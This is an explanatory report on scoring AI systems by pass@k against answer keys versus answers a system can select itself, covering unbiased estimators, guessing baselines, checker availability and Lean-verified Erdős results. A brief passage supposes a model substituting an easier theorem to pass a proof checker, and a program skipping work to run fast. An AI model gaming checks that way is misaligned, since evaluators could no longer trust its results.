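# Pass@k with an answer key versus answers a system can select itself, as measures of AI capability

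## Two ways to score many attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks an AI system solves when it gets k tries at each, counting a task as solved if at least one try is correct. Researchers use it mostly to test language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and mostly on tasks where a machine can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Users usually want one answer, so a person or program has to choose among the tries, and may choose a wrong one even when another is correct. A score that counts only the chosen answers is therefore never higher than pass@k, and is sometimes far lower.

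### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. A different token early on can lead to a different program or proof.

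A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make every run identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ slightly, and occasionally the difference is enough to change which token the model outputs.

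The result of any single run is partly luck. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that a system may succeed nine times in ten on one task and half the time on another. It may also fail a task today that it passed yesterday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. An attempt, or sample, is one complete, independent try by a system at a task. The pool is the set of attempts at one task, from which an answer may be chosen.

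### Checkers and answer keys

A checker is anything that judges an attempt right or wrong, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, a person, or another model. Each kind has faults. According to Anthropic, checks written as code are fast and repeatable but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Models used as judges handle free-form answers better, but people have to calibrate them. Human experts' judgments are the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive to get.

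A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a checker attached. Its makers choose tasks whose answers they already have or can test for, so that they can grade the results. A user, however, normally asks because they don't have the answer. An oracle checker uses ground truth that the system could not consult in real use. Whether a checker is an oracle depends on the situation as much as on the checker. For example, a test suite is an oracle if the user would have no tests, but it is an ordinary tool if a programmer wrote the tests before the code.

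Checkers also make mistakes. A test suite, for example, will pass a program that fails only on inputs the suite doesn't include. A wrong attempt that a checker accepts is called a false positive.

### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" The correct answer is 401. Two attempts give 401. Five give 467, which wrongly includes the 66 numbers divisible by both. The other three give 533, 400 and 334.

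Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over tasks. Two of the ten attempts here are correct, so this task contributes 0.2 to the average. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct according to the checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this coverage. With k = 10, the task counts as solved and contributes 1. With k = 5, the result depends on which five attempts are drawn, and a random five include the correct answer, 401, about 78% of the time.

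A selector is the rule or model that picks the answer to submit from a pool. Deployable selection uses only information available when the system is in use, which rules out the number 401 in the back of the book. Selected accuracy is the share of tasks on which the answer picked by deployable selection is correct. On the toy task it depends entirely on the selector:

- A majority vote submits 467 and scores 0.
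- A random pick scores 0.2 on average, the same as pass@1.
- A second model that reads each attempt's working against the question might notice the words "but not by both", submit 401 and score 1.

Pass@10 is 1 in all three cases because the pool is the same. A selector can't score higher than pass@10, since it can only submit an answer from the pool. The most it can improve on a reference answer, such as the first attempt, is the oracle gap, which is the pool's coverage minus the reference answer's accuracy. If the first attempt was 467, which is wrong, the gap on this task is 1. Over many tasks with two correct attempts in each pool of ten, the gap would average 0.8.

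Now suppose the second model wrongly accepts one of the 467s along with both 401s. Submitting one of the accepted attempts at random then gives the right answer two times in three. With a thousand attempts in the same proportions, the chance would still be two in three, because false positives would increase along with right answers. The share of accepted attempts that are correct sets the precision ceiling, which is the limit that selected accuracy approaches as the number of attempts grows.

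When the checker is the answer key, pass@k rises with k for any system that succeeds at all. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates this with a twenty-sided die on which one face counts as success. The die has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, though each roll fails 95% of the time. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that people who get one usable result from ten tries call the tool junk, but allows an exception for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no human waiting on each try. For users who need the tool to work every time, a separate measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all k attempts succeed. At a success rate of 75% per attempt, three in a row succeed only about 42% of the time.

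### From SPoC to Codex

The measure comes from research on generating programs from descriptions. Much of the earlier work scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference program. This is a poor guide because "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" look different but do the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) ran the programs instead. It collected 18,356 short C++ programs from a competition site and paid crowdworkers to describe each line in something close to plain English. A translation model then proposed 100 candidate lines of code for each description. A search procedure combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination, and compiled and ran each one on a few public tests until a program passed them all or the search reached its limit on trials.

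The system then had to output one final program that passed both the public tests and hidden tests that the search had not used. Taking the most probable translation of every line succeeded about a quarter of the time. With a budget of 100 trials, the best method succeeded 44.7% of the time. Kulal and colleagues also calculated an "oracle success rate", the highest rate an unlimited search could achieve with its candidate lines. This was 55.2% on programs for unseen problems and 71.4% on programs described by unseen crowdworkers.

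The 44.7% is a selected accuracy because the search used only the public tests, which came with the task. The hidden tests were meant to catch incorrect programs that passed the public ones. The oracle figure was reported separately under its own name.

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) likewise reported two kinds of score for a system that converts functions from one programming language to another. One score gave credit if any of N candidates passed the unit tests, and the other only if the most probable candidate did. Giving credit for any correct answer among 25 candidates raised accuracy by up to 33.7 percentage points over generating a single candidate. The paper added that, in real use, compiling the candidates or building tests from the original function would be a better way to select one than comparing probabilities.

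The definition of pass@k now in use comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on public code from GitHub. (Since May 2025 OpenAI has used the name for a different product, a software engineering agent.) The paper also introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to the SPoC paper. In their description, a model generates k programs per problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the unit tests.

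I think it is fair to call this a different measure from the one in SPoC.

SPoC's search could use only the public tests and had to submit one program. On HumanEval, the same tests select and grade the programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that pass@k amounts to letting an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" choose the best of k samples. They also described a user without such an oracle, a programmer with an autocomplete tool who has no tests to run and does not want to read a hundred suggestions.

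For that user they tried a selector that needs no tests. The model has already assigned a probability to each token it wrote, so one can average the logarithms of those probabilities over a program and submit the program with the highest mean. They reported the outcome for Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions:

| What the score counts | HumanEval problems solved |
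|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| 100 attempts, submitting the one with the highest mean log-probability | 44.5% |
| 100 attempts, with the unit tests choosing | 77.5% |

The step from 37.7% to 44.5% probably understates the gain from ranking, because the two figures seem to come from different temperatures. The caption gives a temperature of 0.8 for all these figures, but elsewhere the paper says that it computed pass@1 for Codex-S at temperature zero, where single attempts do best, and it lists a pass@1 of only 32.2% at 0.8. Ranking by mean log-probability beat a random pick from the same pool by 11.6 points on average over pool sizes from 1 to 100, but most of the gap to 77.5% remained.

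Three sample problems in the paper help explain why the gap is so large. On a single attempt, the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9 when asked to add one to every number in a list, 0.17 when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 when asked to decode a string scrambled in groups of three characters. In 100 independent attempts, it would be practically certain to succeed at least once on each of the first two problems and would have about a 39% chance on the third. The first two problems therefore have nearly identical pass@100 scores, although a programmer who took one suggestion for the summing problem would get a wrong program about five times in six.

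These percentages are long out of date as a measure of current ability. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, puts frontier models at or above 95% on HumanEval and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmark. On harder tasks, the two scores still differ. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) found that a recent open model solved 72.33% of a set of competition programming tasks on its first attempt and 84.07% in at least one of five attempts. Every practical selector scored between those two figures.

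Laboratories and testers also differ in what they count. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash reports pass@1 unless otherwise noted, and its "single attempt" settings exclude majority voting. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly within a run and counted the run as solved if any submission was right. They also scored runs without feedback on only the first or the last submission, which they considered arguably closer to real use, and solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

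The three Codex-S success rates are relevant to different uses of the system. A programmer who took one suggestion could expect a success rate of about 37.7% on problems of this kind. A product that generated 100 programs and showed the top-ranked one could reach 44.5%, with about a hundred times the computation. Programmers who had already written tests as good as HumanEval's could reach 77.5% by running all 100 programs and keeping one that passed. That rate is also the relevant one for a researcher asking whether the model can produce a correct program at all. For a user without tests, the difference between 77.5% and 44.5% is about 54 of the 164 problems, on which the pool contained a correct program but a wrong one ranked first.

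## Calculating pass@k and the score that guessing would get

To measure pass@100 on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts at each problem. They could have generated only 100 and checked whether any was correct, as the SPoC team had done, and the result would have been right on average. But each problem would then have scored either 0 or 1, so a second run could have given a noticeably different total. The extra attempts reduce this noise because they make it possible to calculate the average score over every possible group of 100.

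### Counting the groups that miss

Two of the ten attempts at the divisibility question were correct. There are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 56 of them come entirely from the eight wrong attempts. So 22.2% of the groups contain no right answer, and the estimate of pass@5 for this task is 77.8%.

In general, let n be the number of attempts at a task and c the number that were correct, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n−c, k) groups without a correct attempt, so for one task

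pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k contains a success, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates across tasks.

The formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Any particular group of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over all such groups, which overlap, so their results are not independent, but this does not change the expected value of the average. The expected share of groups that fail entirely is therefore (1 − p)^k, whatever the value of n.

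Suppose a task has 200 attempts, 10 of them correct, and k = 10. If we draw ten attempts at random, one at a time, the first is wrong with probability 190/200, the second with probability 189/199 if the first was wrong, and so on down to 181/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a probability of 0.591 that all ten are wrong, so the estimate of pass@10 is 40.9%.

Software should multiply fractions in the same way, because C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58 and dividing numbers that large can cause rounding errors. *UpBench* (2025), a paper on a benchmark of real labour-market jobs, gives a convenient formula, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − k/j) over every whole number j from n−c+1 to n.

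These calculations assume that the attempts are independent tries at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on agents that write code, criticises the practice of entering the number of test cases as n when there is only one program, which violates this assumption. A program that passes nine of its ten tests would then get a pass@2 of 100%, even though it is wrong.

### Why the obvious shortcut comes out low

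Estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. With 10 correct attempts out of 200, this plug-in estimate of pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, which is 0.8 points below the unbiased figure. The difference is larger when n is close to k. For pass@5 on the divisibility question, the plug-in estimate is 67.2%, while the unbiased figure is 77.8%.

The plug-in is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the pool and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same wrong attempt can come up twice, and drawing it again adds no new chance of success. The bias also follows from the shape of 1 − (1 − p)^k plotted against p. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

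Suppose the true success rate is 5% and an evaluator makes only ten attempts. True pass@10 is 40.1%. About 60% of the time, all ten attempts fail and the plug-in estimate is 0. About 32% of the time, exactly one succeeds and the estimate is 65%. The average estimate over all outcomes is 28.3%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the average estimate and the true value does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A laboratory that makes more attempts per task would therefore appear to have a better model at the same k.

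The right n depends on how much noise is tolerable. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst case and recommends setting n to two to four times k. On MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems, it lists worst-case 95% margins of 1.4 and 2.0 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a 30-problem mathematics contest would have margins nearly six times as wide.

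Extra attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks if the aim is to predict performance on other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

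They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a task with no successes. The formula gives 0 for every k, and the usual standard error is also 0, but the true success rate may be higher. After 200 straight failures, a rate as high as 1.5% is still within the usual 95% confidence limit, and that rate would give a pass@100 of 78%.

### Choosing a temperature for each k

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. They attribute this to the greater diversity of attempts at higher temperatures, since pass@k needs only one attempt to be correct.

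Suppose a model attempts two tasks. At a low temperature, it solves the first task 90% of the time and always makes the same mistake on the second, so its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@100 is 50%. At a higher temperature, it solves the first task only 70% of the time but solves the second 2% of the time. Pass@1 falls to 36%, while pass@100 rises to 93% because a hundred attempts almost always include a success on the first task and usually include one on the second.

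Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6 for up to 250 attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. They chose it after trying four values between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 problems. A paper that tunes the temperature separately for each k may report the best pass@1 and the best pass@100 side by side. Both scores can be correct, but their difference is not the oracle gap of any actual pool of attempts.

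### Average accuracy does not determine coverage

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.73^10, or about 4%, and pass@10 would be 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated pass@10 from the model's measured success rate on each of 128 problems and got 61%.

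This is because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If it never solved them and did equally well on each of the other 84, its success rate on those 84 would be 41%, and pass@10 over the whole set would be roughly 65%. Differences among the 84 account for the last few points. Iyengar found that Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, tends to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates, so adding a second model would help less than one might hope.

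An average of 27% is compatible with any pass@10 from 27% to 96%. It is 27% if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, because retrying then doesn't help. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models in *BEYOND PASS@k*, a different paper from the one on coding agents. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%.

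A reader can't calculate pass@k from a benchmark's published average accuracy. Putting that average into 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates coverage, as the 96% for Llama shows. Applying the formula to each task's own observed rate tends to understate it.

### When there are fewer than k attempts

The unbiased formula needs at least k attempts per task, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no other unbiased formula works with fewer. With n attempts, the expected value of any formula is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. True pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k, so if k is greater than n, the two can't be equal for every p.

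Researchers who want pass@1,000 but can make only a few attempts per task must therefore add an assumption, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. They usually assume that the tasks' success rates follow a simple distribution, estimate its shape from all the tasks together, and calculate pass@k from that shape. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues tested this approach on three programming benchmarks in a 2026 workshop paper, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. On a benchmark where many success rates were close to zero, they found it useful to allow explicitly for tasks that the model never solves.

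Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured how much the assumption helps. They used five attempts per task to predict results for k = 60, then compared the predictions with estimates from 80 attempts. Their error figure averages two scores, pass^60 and the mean of pass@1 through pass@60. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the plug-in was off by 13.7 points and the fitted distribution by 1.4. On small sets of competition mathematics problems, the fitted distribution was off by about 5 to 7 points. They still recommend the ordinary formula when there are at least k attempts per task.

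These forecasts depend on the assumed shape, and adding tasks doesn't change that. If an evaluator makes one attempt per task, models A and B each succeed on about half the tasks, however many tasks there are, so the evaluator can't tell from the results which model has a pass@10 of 99.9%. A second attempt at each task would separate them. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. For every k above n, two different distributions of difficulty can produce exactly the same pattern of successes in n attempts but have different pass@k.

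They also used Brown and colleagues' published data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem, to work out what 16 attempts per problem could have shown. Even without ordinary sampling noise, 16 attempts would have left the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. If most problems are already solved, a factor that large may change coverage by only a few points, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how often the system will still fail.

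If a system solves 80% of tasks within 16 attempts, we know without a forecast that its pass@1,000 is at least 80%, because more attempts can't lower coverage. Its failure on the other 20% does not, by itself, rule out a pass@1,000 of nearly 100%. Ye (2026) likewise concludes in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that the data support only lower bounds when k is much larger than n.

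Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings of models when there are few attempts. They propose estimating each model's underlying success rate instead, with a range of plausible values.

### What guessing scores

If the checker looks only at the final answer, a system that knows nothing about the subject can still get a high pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. Four guesses are certain to include it if none are repeated. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses give a pass@256 of 23%.

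A test set may contain fewer different answers than its format suggests. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on probability problems from a benchmark called OMEGA. It reached 100% coverage with 8,192 attempts per problem, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among those 30 would reach 99% coverage with about 136 guesses per problem.

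Most benchmarks fall between these cases. They don't give the model a list of options, but some answers are much more common than others. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how well a guesser can score using only how common each answer is. They used the same 128 MATH problems as Brown and colleagues and counted how often each answer occurred in the benchmark's training set, a separate collection of problems from the same source. The ten most common answers were 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. Their guesser submits the k most common answers to every problem without reading it.

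They compared this with k attempts by a model, and with a mixed strategy that uses ten attempts by the model and fills the remaining places from the list. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the one above, the results at k = 1,000 were:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Problems with a correct answer among them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts by the model | 97% |
| 10 attempts by the model, then 990 common answers | 91% |
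| 1,000 common answers | 73% |

The model's last 990 attempts gained only six points over a list that takes no effort to produce. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gain was seven points, from 87% to 94%. At k = 100, the mixed strategy and the smaller model both scored 83%.

To show what a model adds, Yona and colleagues subtract the guesser's coverage from the model's and divide by the share of problems that the guesser misses. For the larger Llama this gives (97 − 73) / (100 − 73), or 89%. The result was negative for every model in the Pythia family, a set of older open models. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt to 57% in 10,000. Guessing from the list of common answers reached 73% with a tenth as many attempts.

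They then read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B reached the correct answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one of the nine, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the correct answer.

The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the list of guesses never repeats an answer, whereas a model's 1,000 attempts usually contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. The list also reflects which answers are common in problems from that source. Even so, the comparison is the right check on whether 57% coverage is evidence of hidden mathematical skill. The same test on 128 factual questions gives another reason for caution, because at large k the list beat all four Google models tested. Some types of question have few possible answers. For example, the training set had only 52 different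 answers to questions about which position an athlete plays.

### Reading the working

Guessing does not explain every rare success. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the answer key had marked correct. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and they graded three solutions to each problem they chose. They grouped the problems by how often the model solved them:

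| Model's success rate on the problem | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matters most for pass@k at large k, because its problems take many attempts to solve. If the model had been guessing on them, most of its reasoning should have been nonsense. Eleven of the twelve solutions to correctly labelled problems were sound, though they cover only four problems.

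The other three solutions answered a question about a man who bets on horse races. He loses $5, wins $11, then loses one and a half times what he won, which is $16.50. His average loss is $3.50 per race. The answer key gives $3 because it mistakenly puts the third loss at $15, so the three solutions that matched it were false positives. This was also the only one of the 128 problems on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts, so the mistake in the key kept its coverage below 100%.

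The GSM8K and Pythia results are compatible. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could do most of the GSM8K problems, and solved 84 of the 128 more than three-quarters of the time. Pythia could do very little of MATH, so lucky answers made up a large share of its successes. An evaluator can tell which situation applies by calculating the guesser's score at the same k and reading a sample of solutions to the problems the model rarely gets right.

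Guessing is much less of a concern when the answer is long. Guessing from a list of common numbers, for example, won't produce a program that passes a suite of tests. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Very large k, and two other summaries

Pass@k gives more credit for rare successes as k grows, whatever their source. If the success rate p is above zero, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, shrinks towards zero. An even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, so a task that the system solves once in a million tries needs about 693,000. With unlimited attempts, pass@k becomes the share of tasks that the system has any chance of solving.

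For a language model, that share can be 100% simply because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, however small, and therefore gives some probability to every answer that fits within the length limit. As Brown and colleagues note, such a model would achieve perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Many evaluators cut off the least likely tokens, as Chen and colleagues did for Codex. This can make some answers impossible, so pass@k at infinity depends partly on the cutoff. Researchers disagree about what high coverage at large but finite k reveals about a model before further training.

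Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ (tau), a measure with an explicit threshold for reliability. It is the share of tasks on which the system's success rate is at least τ. Cover@0.2 is the share of tasks that the system solves at least one time in five, and Cover@0.8 is the share it solves at least four times in five.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). A task with success rate p counts towards Cover@τ for every τ up to p, and the weights from 0 to p add up to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the task's pass@k. At k = 1, every τ has equal weight, and the result is average accuracy. At k = 100, 63% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%, and 95% on values below 3%. Pass@100 is therefore almost the same whether the system solves a task one time in five or every time.

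The choice of τ can change which system looks better. Dragoi and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is trained to make successful answers more likely. On a set of integration problems, two of the methods, GRPO and KL-Cov, had similar average accuracy (59.7% and 58.6%). GRPO scored higher on Cover@0.2 (66.0% to 62.0%), but KL-Cov scored higher on Cover@0.8 (56.3% to 48.7%).

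Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, applies a stricter standard as k grows. Milletarì and Kundu credit it to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents, and give an unbiased estimate that counts groups in the same way as the one for pass@k:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If nine of ten attempts at a task succeed, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only successes, so pass^5 is 50%. The plug-in estimate, 0.9^5, is 59%. It is biased upwards here because it allows the same success to be drawn more than once.

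For a given average accuracy, differences in difficulty between tasks lower pass@k and raise pass^k. Models A and B show how far apart the summaries can be:

| Measure | Model A: solves every task half the time | Model B: always solves half the tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Pass^10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Model A is the better choice for someone with a perfect checker and time for ten attempts. The models are equally accurate for a user who must rely on a single answer, but B has a practical advantage because the user can learn which tasks it handles and give it only those.

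## Deciding whether the checker will be available in use

Suppose a paper reports a pass@100 of 80%. How close a user can get to 80% depends on whether they can run the paper's checker before the answer is due, on how many attempts, and at what cost. A user who can run it on all 100 attempts can submit one that passes. If only the evaluator can run it, the user has to pick an answer some other way, and selected accuracy is the relevant measure.

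A checker's availability is separate from its accuracy. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "oracle verifier" for a checker that never accepts a wrong attempt, and they include proof checkers. This report uses "oracle" for a checker that is unavailable to the user, so a proof checker, which anyone can download and run, is not an oracle. An answer key is an oracle for most users, however accurate it is.

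| Checker | Who can run it in use | Cost of one more check | Score that describes use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Anyone with a formal statement of the problem | Computer time | Pass@k |
| Measurement, such as running time | Anyone who can run the candidates | Computer time | Best of k, measured again |
| Tests the user already has | That user | Computer time | Pass@k, minus false positives |
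| Hidden benchmark tests | The evaluator | Unavailable to the user | Selected accuracy |
| Answer key | Usually only the evaluator | Unavailable to most users | Selected accuracy |
| Human expert | Anyone who can get the expert's time | Hours or days of skilled work | Pass@m, where m is the number of attempts the expert reads |

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write out a mathematical proof in enough detail for a computer to check it. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. The user needs a statement of the theorem in Lean, but doesn't need to know a proof or even whether the theorem is true.

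If a proof assistant's kernel is available in use, the system can run each attempt through it and submit one that passes, so selected accuracy equals coverage at every k. If no attempt passes, the system can tell the user that it failed, whereas a majority vote would still submit an answer.

Brown and colleagues used two Llama-3 models to generate 10,000 attempts at each of 130 problems from MiniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems in formal languages. Given enough attempts, both models solved more problems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, solved in one attempt. A user with Lean could have benefited from those extra attempts. The 130 problems came from the MATH benchmark, and the same models also reached high coverage on MATH in ordinary English, but a user there would have had thousands of conflicting answers and no answer key to choose between them.

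Models now use the checker while they work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It could check drafts in Lean throughout, so a single attempt could include many failed drafts. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

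Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various settings. Counting every attempt, it resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

The result of five out of 68 reflects real performance, because nobody needed to know the answers in advance to pick out the successful attempts. It is not a clean pass@k, however, because the attempts differed in number, budget and settings.

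Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n if n is large enough. One successful attempt cost $405 and took 27 hours, and the other cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Bloom then studied the proof and recast it in terms of lattices to understand it, but Lean had already verified that it was correct.

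Even when checking is free, the attempts cost money. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 for two resolutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five resolutions, or over $44,000 each. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded.

Lean can also reject work that a mathematician would accept. A correct argument may rely on a known theorem that nobody has yet added to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and the model must then prove that theorem too. Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongful rejections less serious than false positives because a system can keep trying until something passes. Retrying helps if the problem is specific to one draft, but a missing theorem is an obstacle to every draft that needs it. Coverage measured in Lean may therefore understate a system's mathematical ability.

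### Formal statements that miss the point

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement captures the question someone meant to ask.

Problem 741 on Bloom's website of Erdős problems shows how versions of a problem can differ. It concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. Density is calculated by taking the share among the numbers up to N and letting N grow, but for some sets this share never settles. Mathematicians then use an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest such level. An AI agent in an earlier project disproved the conjecture for sets whose share settles and proved it for upper density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the version for lower density is still open. A benchmark that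 contained only one of these versions would have recorded a valid result without settling the other two.

For their own benchmark, they used a program called Comparator to check that a model proved exactly the statement they had set, with the same definitions. This prevents a model from substituting an easier theorem, but it can't catch a mistake in the statement itself. Bloom therefore read all 18 statements that software had translated into Lean for the project. The other 50 came from a public library, and when the library had several versions of a problem, he chose the one closest to the original.

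The risk of mistranslation depends on the subject. It is relatively low for *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, because its statements mostly involve integers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects can rest on long chains of definitions, each of which may differ slightly from what the problem's author meant. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the mathematical significance of the sequence conjectures is uncertain, so an evaluator may have to choose between statements that are easy to translate and problems that mathematicians care about.

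A person has to read each statement only once, however many attempts a system makes, so human labour does not grow with k. That person should also check whether the problem is really open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, which another AI system then translated into Lean. One of the listed problems was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Lean proof of such a problem is still valid, but it is not evidence that the model solved something new.

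### Measurements and tests

An engineer who wants a faster sorting routine can run 100 candidates, time them and keep the fastest, without knowing how fast the best possible routine would be. An evaluator would use the same measurement, so the best result from 100 attempts is a fair score for this use. The engineer must also check that the routine sorts correctly, since a program can run fast by skipping part of the work. Timings vary from run to run, and the lowest of 100 is partly luck, so the engineer should time the winner again.

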